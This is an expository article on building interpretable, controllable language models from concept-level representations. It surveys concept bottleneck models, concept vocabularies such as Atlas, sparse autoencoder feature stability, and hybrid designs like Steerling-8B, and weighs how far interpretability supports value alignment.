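# Building interpretable, controllable and value-aligned AI from concept-level representations

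## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic with many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The developers choose the examples and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the finished network follows and usually cannot find those rules by looking at the weights.

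One family of proposals for dealing with this starts from concepts, meaning ideas a person can recognise and name, such as "bone spur", "insult" or "sarcasm". Developers would build the network to compute its output from a concept-level representation, a set of variables that each stand for one concept. A person could then see which concepts produced an answer and correct the wrong ones. Some researchers hope that people could also use these concepts to specify what the system should pursue, so that interpretability, control and alignment with human values would all come from the design.

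### Hidden states and logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text the network computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, which summarises the token there together with its context. The last step turns this list into a score for every token that the model could produce. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from the company Guide Labs, write $h$ for the hidden state and $W_y$ for a list of weights, equally long, that belongs to the output token $y$. The score is

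$$\ell_y = h^{\top} W_y,$$

which means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. This raw score is the logit. A standard formula then converts all the logits into probabilities. When there are only two possible outcomes, one logit $\ell$ is enough, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a positive logit gives more.

This arithmetic doesn't give any single entry of the hidden state a meaning. For example, a hidden state of (2, 1) and output weights of (1, 1) give a logit of 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2) and (−1, 1), and the logit is still 3. The same holds for any other rotation, provided that the rest of the network's weights rotate as well. So two networks can behave identically while the first entries of their hidden states hold quite different numbers.

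In practice the freedom is not complete. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that some coordinates do stand out in trained transformers, the design behind most language models. They tentatively attributed this to a detail of Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. However, the fact that a coordinate stands out statistically does not show what it represents.

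Researchers who try to label entries often find that one entry responds to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this polysemanticity in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They also count some reusable units of information as concepts even though people have no word for them, and a network may compute partly with such units. Madsen and colleagues use "concept" more narrowly, in a way that fits the proposal better. Their concept is a pair of a variable that helps produce the output and a description that a person can understand.

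### Explaining a model afterwards, or building it to be readable

In post-hoc interpretability, researchers try to work out what a finished model's numbers mean. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to name the features. Madsen and colleagues point to experiments in which training runs with different random starting points produced different dictionaries, and partly random dictionaries matched trained ones on some standard tests.

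In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) tested a third kind of tool, which highlights the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. Adebayo randomised the classifier's last layer and then applied fifteen such methods, which still produced plausible-looking pictures. This is a good reason not to judge a method by how plausible its output looks, but it doesn't discredit all post-hoc work. In some of that work, researchers switch off or replace an internal component and measure the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues consider this the strongest kind of evidence available, though resource-intensive and often incomplete.

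Intrinsic interpretability (some developers say "inherent") builds the readable parts into the model's structure and training. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a design intrinsic if the readable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. They still call it intrinsic if some information bypasses the readable parts through a side channel, but they treat this as a concession that improves performance with some loss of fidelity.

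### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for building models to be readable from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she limits the argument mainly to decisions that can badly hurt people, such as those made in bail hearings and medicine.

In Rudin's usage, an explanation of a black box is a second model that approximates the first. Rudin argues that every explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. Even an explanation that closely matches the black box's outputs can rely on different variables. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to scores from COMPAS, a proprietary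 tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It found that race helped to predict the scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

The other part concerns accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability must cost performance, and sets COMPAS, with its more than 130 factors, against a machine-learned list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and false predictions. (The long form has a further drawback: if clerks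 mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms contain an error.)

Rudin explains why a simple model does so well in terms of the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict about equally well on a given dataset. When the data allow many different good models, at least one of them is probably simple. In a 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin reports that she and her collaborators have since proved versions of this claim for noisy data.

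The accuracy argument is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, unlike pixels or tokens. For images, Rudin could point to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues cite Rudin to support the view that large models can be readable and still perform well, but Rudin told AIhub in August 2026 that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them.

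### The concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from its input, then predicts the output from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea from image recognition. If $x$ is the input, $c$ the true values of $k$ concepts and $y$ the correct output, one function, $g$, estimates the concepts as $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and another, $f$, predicts the output as $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. To convert an ordinary network, developers resize one of its layers to $k$ entries and train each entry to match one concept.

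Training uses two losses, which are measures of error that the procedure tries to make small. The concept loss $L_C$ compares the estimated concepts with human labels, and the task loss $L_Y$ compares the prediction with the correct output. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to the true concept values. In use, $f$ then receives estimates, which it never met in training.
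- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the estimates that $g$ produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y + \lambda L_C$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much a concept error counts against a task error. As it shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues tried all of these on two problems. The first was grading arthritis in knee X-rays (36,369 examples) using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. In the table, the knee error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3. The multitask network also predicts the concepts, but as a by-product.

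| Model | Knee grade error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knees. On the birds, the sequential model made over a third more mistakes than the ordinary network, so Koh and colleagues' word "comparable" seems generous for it. The bottleneck models represented the concepts better than a probe could recover them from an ordinary network, getting 3% of the bird attributes wrong against the probe's 9%. When the researchers pasted each species onto a new kind of background, the bottleneck models had an error rate of about 48%, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

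The more novel result came from correcting concepts. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten estimates for each X-ray with the true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers simulated these corrections using values from the dataset, without involving a doctor. For the birds, they also assumed that all members of a species share the same attributes and that experts never misjudge them, which they acknowledge makes the results optimistic. In a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, however, correcting the concepts made the knee grades slightly less accurate, because the entries no longer matched the intended concepts well. This work dates from 2020 and concerns small image classifiers, but the basic design has changed little since.

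### A worked example

An invented moderation filter shows the mechanics. It estimates the probability that a post should come down, and it uses two concepts. For one post the estimates are 0.9 for "insult" and 0.8 for "medical context". The last step is a weighted sum, in which "insult" has a weight of +2.0, "medical context" has a weight of −1.5, and a constant bias of −0.2 applies to every post:

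$$\ell = (0.9 \times 2.0) + (0.8 \times -1.5) - 0.2 = 1.8 - 1.2 - 0.2 = 0.4$$

A logit of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.60. The sum also shows that the insult raised the logit by 1.8 and the medical context lowered it by 1.2.

Suppose a moderator sees that the post has nothing to do with medicine and sets "medical context" to 0. Setting a concept variable to a chosen value is called an intervention. The logit rises to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83. Because the last step is a plain sum, the moderator could have predicted the change without running the filter again.

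The intervention changes only the filter's estimate, so it can't show whether medical context ought to matter. The arithmetic would be the same even if the "insult" variable also responded to something else, such as a dialect, a problem researchers call leakage.

### Readable, controllable, aligned

The filter is readable and controllable, and it is easy to assume that these properties come together. They don't.

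If a filter computes its removal score directly from the hidden state and only displays the two concept estimates next to it, a moderator could change "medical context" from 0.8 to 0 without affecting the score. Koh and colleagues' multitask network works like this, and it made the fewest mistakes on the birds, so developers who care only about accuracy have some reason to prefer it. Side channels create a milder version of the problem. If the last step receives the raw post as well as the concepts, editing "medical context" has some effect, but evidence of a medical context can still reach the output through the post. Barez and colleagues stress that even finding a mechanism and confirming it by experiment does not automatically give researchers reliable control over the behaviour.

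If someone adds a third concept, "criticism of the government", to the original filter with a weight of +3.0, the filter becomes a tool for censorship, even though every contribution is still visible and every intervention still works. The weights express somebody's values, and the bottleneck does not determine whose values they are.

Some of the literature separates interpretability from value alignment. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) treats interpretability and the encoding of values as two separate uses of imposed structure. It lists concept bottleneck models under interpretability and a different set of systems under values, such as one that generates text through a deliberation among simulated people with different perspectives. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, define interpretability as how well people can understand a model's internal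 behaviour and alignment as whether the model behaves in line with human goals and values. Despite their title, they argue only that understanding is a basic requirement for alignment, so a model could be well understood and still be misaligned.

### The chain of claims

To get from a readable filter to a value-aligned AI system, one has to accept roughly five claims:

1. A usable set of concepts exists. People can name and label concepts that between them contain what the model needs for its task, a property known as completeness.
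2. A capable model can compute through these concepts. It does not lose so much performance that nobody would use it, and it does not leave most of the work to a residual, the part of the hidden state that no concept accounts for.
3. Each concept variable means what its label says.
4. Editing the variables changes behaviour as intended and leaves other behaviour alone.
5. People can express their values in these terms, precisely enough to train or steer a model by them. This presupposes that people and the model carve up situations in the same way (concept alignment).

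The full proposal depends on every one of its claims, but parts of it are worthwhile on their own. A model that satisfies the first four claims would be useful to a radiologist even if the claim about values turns out to be false.

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for an inherently interpretable model. The concept variables must be part of the computation that produces the output. The contribution assigned to a variable must predict what happens when someone edits that variable. The edits must stay within the kinds of states that training covered. The descriptions must be accurate, and the variables must together account for a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported openly. These conditions cover much of the second, third and fourth claims in the chain, but none of them mentions values. Madsen and colleagues also state that they do not claim to make the entire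 model understandable to humans.

Adebayo, the co-founder and chief executive of Guide Labs, states the hope most strongly. In a 2026 revision of his essay, under the heading "Alignment without Finetuning", he says developers can correct harmful behaviour in the company's language model, Steerling-8B, without retraining it, by suppressing the responsible concepts while the model runs. This comes close to asserting the whole chain, at least where "values" means avoiding harmful outputs, and the claim comes from a company that builds such models.

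In *From Found to Designed*, a position paper without experiments, Shani (2026) calls for language models that contain concepts by design. Shani expects concepts from human-made sources to improve both interpretability and alignment, but lists "whose concepts?" among the open questions. Gao and colleagues are more moderate. They think readable designs can stay competitive, but that forcing a model's variables to match human concepts may limit what the model can express or require extra labelling, a drawback they call an alignment tax. Koh and colleagues (2020) made no claims about values and had in mind settings like medicine, where practitioners already agree on the relevant concepts.

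Barez and colleagues are the most cautious. They say the belief that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested. They also question concept bottlenecks in particular, because the most worrying safety failures may be ones that nobody has thought of, and a list of concepts drawn up in advance may not include them.

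## Where the concepts come from

The first claim in the chain is that people can name and label all the concepts a model needs. This was fairly easy for the knee X-rays, because doctors already had names for the ten signs. Language models write about almost anything, and nobody has a ready-made list of concepts that broad.

Shani sorts the sources of concepts into two kinds. Externally grounded concepts come from resources that people have defined, such as a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them). Internally induced concepts come from a model's own representations. Shani expects external concepts to be easier to interpret and internal ones to keep more of a network's flexibility. Developers can introduce either kind at any of four points: the training objective, the architecture, text generation, or analysis afterwards. For example, they can build a knowledge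 graph into a network's layers, or leave the network unchanged and use the graph to check its finished answers. Shani finds that researchers working at these points often pursue similar ideas under different names, and that they have no shared benchmark for comparing results.

Developers get their concept vocabularies from experts, from lists that a language model writes, from features found in a trained model, or from automatic annotation of large amounts of text. Automatic annotation doesn't fit neatly into Shani's scheme, because the concepts come from human writing but another model picks them out.

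### Experts and language models as annotators

Expert labels are expensive and often don't exist. Many newer bottleneck models for images therefore use a language model to write the list of concepts ("the object is round") and a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, to identify which ones apply to each image. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost this way and how much of it a few expert labels can recover.

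The hybrid method uses the vision-language model only to place images in a space where similar ones lie close together. Experts label a few images. For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process then estimates a new image's label from the labelled images near it, and measures how uncertain that estimate is. This uncertainty also helps choose which concepts the experts should label next.

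The table reports concept accuracy as an F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every instance of a concept with no false positives. Debole and colleagues used the datasets' own labels instead of live experts. The 340 labelled images make up between 0.7% (shapes) and 7% (birds) of the training images.

| Images | Bottleneck, all images labelled | Best of three automatic methods | Bottleneck, 340 images labelled | Hybrid, 340 images labelled |
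|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered 3D shapes | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Skin lesions | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The automatic methods often did their main task well despite poor concepts. One scored 0.96 at spotting a particular red shape but only 0.57 on the concepts meant to explain its answer. Good task performance is therefore no evidence that the concept labels are right.

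A small amount of expert work helps here, although a plain linear classifier with the same labels did as well as the hybrid in two of the eight comparisons. The method only improves the labels for a list of concepts that someone has already written, and the longest list tested had 112.

### Features found in a trained model

A sparse autoencoder seems to avoid the need to write a list of concepts, because it learns its dictionary of features from the model itself. If that dictionary were an inventory of the concepts the model uses, training the autoencoder again should produce much the same dictionary.

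Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders repeatedly, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. They paired each feature in one autoencoder's dictionary with a counterpart in another's. A pair counted as shared if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1) in both the encoder, which detects features, and the decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from them. Two runs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run.

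Many of the features not shared between the two runs would look fine to someone reading their labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its automatically generated description predicted quite well where it would be active. Its nearest counterpart in the other run responded to fragments of longer words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues required features to be similar only in the part of the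 autoencoder that rebuilds the input. Switching off the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as capital letters or pieces of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for the instability. The unstable features differ between runs, but as a group they cover much the same region of hidden-state space. This resembles the freedom to rotate a hidden state without changing the output, because different runs can recover the same plane with different axes. To test the idea, they made artificial data from 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 ordinary features almost every time, while features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This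 shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but not that it accounts for all the instability in real models.

More training helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed hidden states almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour well while its dictionary is still largely arbitrary.

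A high-scoring description doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly.

Some features in a vocabulary found this way recur across training runs, while others depend on the run. If a developer builds a safety rule on a feature that depends on the run, that feature may be missing after the next one. But when Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and kept those that recurred most, the resulting dictionary worked nearly as well as an ordinary one. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a list of what the model truly uses.

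Shani takes this instability as a reason to design concepts into models. It does give reason to distrust concepts found after training, but it doesn't show that designed concepts are more stable. A designed list keeps its names when the model is retrained, but the variables behind those names could still change. Shani acknowledges that researchers have mostly tested the stability of post-hoc methods, and calls extending these tests to concept bottlenecks an open challenge.

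### Atlas: 33,000 concepts from text

Madsen and colleagues needed a vocabulary of concepts broad enough to supervise a general language model, so they built Atlas, which derives concepts from text in three stages. They rejected sparse autoencoder features because these may not mean anything to people, and an existing dictionary of 40,000 common words because single words can't express a topic that runs over several sentences.

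The concepts come from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic and encyclopedic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. The documents were split into 44 million chunks, typically of about 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code), because labels for a whole document blur the separate ideas in it. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, then gave each chunk about 10 to 15 short tags covering its topic, purpose and tone. For a passage about a fishing trip in the Pokémon cartoon, the tags included "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "lure-use". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

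In the second stage, another model converted each distinct tag into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings received similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. A group might contain "missing pet" and "missing dog". Mistral Small rated samples from each group for coherence, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 groups that it rated too low. Mistral Small then wrote a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts.

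The third stage trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million chunks to assign these concepts to any text. The training examples mark concepts as present but never as absent, so the training procedure had to avoid treating every missing label as a "no". The researchers also added labels from their own lists: about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment, bringing the total to 33,732. The annotator applied these labels to about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens, and the concept layer of Steerling-8B learns from the labeled text.

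Mistral Small, the same model that wrote the tags and named the concepts, rated how well the labels fitted the chunks on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts 3.50, but the annotator's predictions for new text, which the final model trains on, averaged only 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success, although the rating instructions describe a 2 as "weakly present/tangentially related". Using the same model to create and rate the labels is less worrying because human raters who checked 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

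### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless cluster and then approve of it. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran a study in which people first had to name concepts without seeing the Atlas labels. As evidence they used "lifted words", words that are unusually common in the chunks that carry a given concept. For a word $w$ and a concept $c$,

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

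If "lure" makes up one word in 1,000 in chunks about fishing and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

In the first phase, nine people saw lifted words for 100 concepts drawn from all parts of the library. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 17% were 1 or 2 (the words looked like noise), and the rest were borderline.

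In the second phase, which covered 34 concepts, eight people rated how well various names fitted the same words, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, and the names that people had written in the first phase averaged 3.50. Two kinds of decoy, both names of other, similar concepts, averaged 2.72 and 2.08. In a direct comparison, the Atlas name beat a human one with a probability of 0.62. Its lead was smallest for the lists that had looked incoherent in the first phase, where one would expect a larger lead if the language model were simply good at making incoherent lists sound sensible.

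This is decent evidence that the naming step works on average, but much weaker evidence about the library as a whole, because the second phase covered about one concept in a thousand. Madsen and colleagues say that the study validates the labelling procedure and not every concept, that some concepts need expertise the raters may have lacked, and that users should audit the concepts further. The raters also saw lists of words instead of the original passages. This made the task harder, which may explain some of the low ratings, but it also means the study can't show whether the annotator applies the labels to the right passages.

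### Concepts without names

Some systems use the word "concept" for representations that people cannot read. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) presents a language model from Meta that works on units larger than tokens. Meta's summary of the paper (2024) defines a concept as a "higher-level semantic representation" that is independent of any particular language. In the model Meta built, each concept stands for one sentence. The model receives sentences as embeddings, lists of numbers that capture meaning, and predicts the embedding of the next sentence. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that uses the same embeddings but learns from errors in individual tokens.

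*FLiP* (2026), a paper on how to interpret such embeddings, reports that they come from a system called SONAR and contain 1,024 numbers each. None of the numbers has a label, so a person learns no more from looking at one of these "concepts" than from looking at an ordinary hidden state. Shani warns in general terms that people easily confuse working above the level of tokens with working on human concepts. Large Concept Models work above the level of tokens but don't provide the named variables that the proposal needs.

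A deeper difficulty is that a model may use concepts that people have no words for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised top players, and Hewitt and colleagues think it may have reflected a general pattern unknown to people. They also expect machine concepts that look familiar to differ from human ones on closer inspection. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rename it as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has examined.

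They propose two remedies. The first is for people to learn machine concepts. In earlier work, Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters. The second is for developers to add new words to a model's vocabulary by freezing the model and training only the new word's embedding, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contain the word. The model behaves exactly as before on prompts without it.

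Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma. When their prompts used the word "ensure" to ask for responses of several hundred words, the model never met the length requirements. It met them much more often when a trained word replaced "ensure". Another trained word made its answers more varied. These two experiments taught the model human concepts. To learn a concept from the model instead, the researchers trained a word on responses that Gemma itself had rated highly or poorly. When prompts asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma rated the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when prompts asked for the opposite. The difference is small, and the word's meaning is close to that of an ordinary English word, "good". The experiments show that new words can control a model, but they give little evidence that people can use them to discover ideas they lacked.

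Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description in ordinary language may be able to do the job of a new word, but they think it would make communication too cumbersome. A concept bottleneck could still use such descriptions, because its labels don't have to be single words. Cases like move 37 are harder because nobody has a description of any length. Others argue that the gap will close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will widen it, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what those systems can do. The chess result suggests that people can learn at least some such concepts, though it involved world champions and a game with fixed rules.

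A list drawn from human writing, such as Atlas, is likely to miss concepts that a model has learned but people haven't. Steerling-8B could capture some of these, because it also learned concepts without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes about 100,000 of them, including one for British spelling and one for broken text encoding. The company names them after training by looking at the tokens each one promotes most. On the company's own measure of coherence, they mostly score between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the labelled concepts. These are again found concepts, and names chosen from a list of tokens will favour ideas that people already recognise.

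### Combining concepts, and choosing them

People combine concepts by rules they can reuse in new situations, which researchers call compositionality. Even a complete list of the concepts in a text doesn't show how they are combined. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same three concepts. Shani argues that no current method guarantees that concepts combine by reusable rules, whether it represents them as points in an embedding space or as nodes in a graph. Researchers have proposed representations with explicit rules of combination, but these remain largely unexplored in modern language models.

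Somebody also has to decide where one concept ends and the next begins. According to Shani, concepts imposed from outside may erase distinctions that a model would otherwise have learned, while concepts left to the model may drift away from how people think. Shani adds that developers usually choose between the two without saying so.

Science accounts for 38% of the concepts in Atlas and medicine for 8%. Madsen and colleagues say this reflects the training text and not an editorial judgement about which fields matter. But they chose the text and balanced the sample across its five categories, which included mathematics and code. The 8 alignment-relevant labels, the closest to human values, depended even more directly on the developers because they came from a list that Guide Labs wrote. These labels cover questions on which people disagree far more than they do about medical concepts such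 as bone spurs.

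## How a language model is made to compute through concepts

A list of concepts affects a model's output only if the model computes that output from the list. Arranging this was fairly simple for image classifiers, since Koh and colleagues could predict a bird's species from named concepts alone. Text classifiers can work the same way. Models that write text need more information than any existing list of concepts supplies, so their designers add a second, unlabeled channel. Much of the design work goes into keeping the model from relying on that channel instead of the concepts.

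### From classifying text to writing it

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built both a classifier and a generator. Building the classifier takes five steps:

1. The researchers ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class. For online reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative, they collected 248 concepts, including "overpriced" and "amazing flavors".
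2. An existing embedding model turns each concept and each text into a list of numbers. The more similar the two lists are, the higher the concept's score for that text.
3. The researchers correct the scores. A negative score becomes 0, and so does the score of any concept that ChatGPT proposed for a different class.
4. They train a language model with a concept layer on top, so that the layer's values follow the corrected scores.
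5. They train a linear layer to predict the class from the concept values, with a penalty that drives many of its weights to zero.

The correction in step 3 raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, to roughly the level of an ordinary classifier, but it uses the correct class of each training example. Suppose a reviewer loved the lobster but wrote a negative review because of the price. The concept "amazing flavors" belongs to the positive class, so the correction sets its training score to 0 even though the text clearly expresses it. The model therefore learns concept values that partly reflect the review's class.

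Generating text is harder because the model has to choose each token from tens of thousands. Suppose a generator computed its output from only four concept variables, for world news, sport, business and technology. "The striker scored a" and "Both teams left the" might both give a high value for sport and the same low values for the rest. The same values produce the same logits, so the generator would have to continue both sentences with the same word. More concepts would help, but they would have to cover grammar, spelling, names and everything else that determines the next word.

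Sun and colleagues therefore gave their generator an unlabelled layer alongside the concept layer, which Gao and colleagues call a hybrid bottleneck. The generator starts from Meta's language model Llama 3 8B and passes its hidden state to both layers. The concept layer computes one value per concept and replaces negative values with 0. The unlabelled layer computes additional unnamed values. A linear layer computes the logits from both sets of values.

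If the unlabelled numbers are enough to predict the next token, however, the concept values may end up with almost no influence. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a small classifier to guess the concept from the unlabelled numbers. At the same time, they train the unlabelled layer to make those guesses as uncertain as possible, which removes information about the concepts. (Researchers call this adversarial training, and the classifier is thrown away afterwards.) The total loss is

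$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_t + \mathcal{L}_d + \mathcal{L}_e + \lambda R(W).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the error in the concepts and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the error in the next token. $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the small classifier's error, and $\mathcal{L}_e$ is lowest when the classifier's predictions are spread evenly over the concepts. $R(W)$ penalises large weights between concepts and tokens.

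One of their tests used the 14 categories of a collection of encyclopedia entries as concepts. Without adversarial training, the concept layer identified a text's category 99% of the time, but setting a concept to a high value produced text of that category only 21% of the time. A concept variable can therefore track the text almost perfectly and still have little effect on what the model writes. With adversarial training, accuracy stayed at 99% and the success rate of setting a concept rose to 76%.

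These generators had at most fourteen concepts, because Sun and colleagues used the categories that came with each dataset.

### A protein model with 718 concepts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a language model can learn from proteins much as it learns from text. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) trained models to fill in masked letters using 718 concepts. Some, such as the organism a protein comes from, are taken from databases. Others, such as electric charge, can be calculated from the sequence, so their labels are much more reliable than labels for sarcasm or tone.

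The models, which range from 24 million to 3 billion parameters, work as follows:

1. A transformer computes a hidden state for every position, including a special token at the start that summarises the whole protein.
2. A concept network estimates a value $\hat{c}_i$ for each concept from this summary. Each concept also has a learned vector $e_i$, and its contribution to the next stage is $z_i = \hat{c}_i e_i$.
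3. Another network computes an unlabelled vector $\tilde{h}$ for each masked position.
4. A linear layer takes the concept vectors and $\tilde{h}$ together and computes a score for every possible letter.

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$. The three terms measure, in order, errors in predicting the masked letters, errors in predicting the concept values (ignoring values missing from the databases), and the similarity between the unlabelled vector and the concept vectors. To reduce leakage, Ismail and colleagues also trained the concept layer independently, as Koh and colleagues define the term.

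The concept values describe the protein as a whole, so they add the same amounts to the letter scores at every masked position. They can change the overall mix of amino acids, for example by making an acidic one more likely everywhere, but only the unlabelled vector can make an amino acid more likely at one position than at another.

The vocabulary has 33 tokens, so a biologist can read the last layer's weights directly. Many of these weights match textbook chemistry. For example, acidic amino acids have negative weights for electric charge and basic ones have positive weights. Ismail and colleagues also trained a deliberately faulty model that could hardly learn one concept, aromaticity. Its weights for that concept were close to zero, so the fault was visible before anyone tried an intervention. Changing the concept's value did not control the output.

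Ismail and colleagues consider an unlabelled channel unavoidable in generation, because no fixed list of concepts covers everything the task needs. They acknowledge that their loss encourages the concepts and the unlabelled channel to carry different information but doesn't guarantee it.

### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Ismail went on to lead the design of the architecture of Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model that learns from the Atlas labels. Most language models write one token after another. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model: it starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Its transformer computes a hidden state $h$ for each position in the usual way. Madsen and colleagues place a concept layer between the transformer and the output weights, which rewrites the hidden state as

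$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat{k}$ is the known part, $\hat{u}$ the unknown part and $\varepsilon$ the residual. They are defined by

$$\hat{k} = k_1 K_1 + \dots + k_n K_n, \qquad \hat{u} = u_1 U_1 + \dots + u_m U_m, \qquad \varepsilon = h - (\hat{k} + \hat{u}).$$

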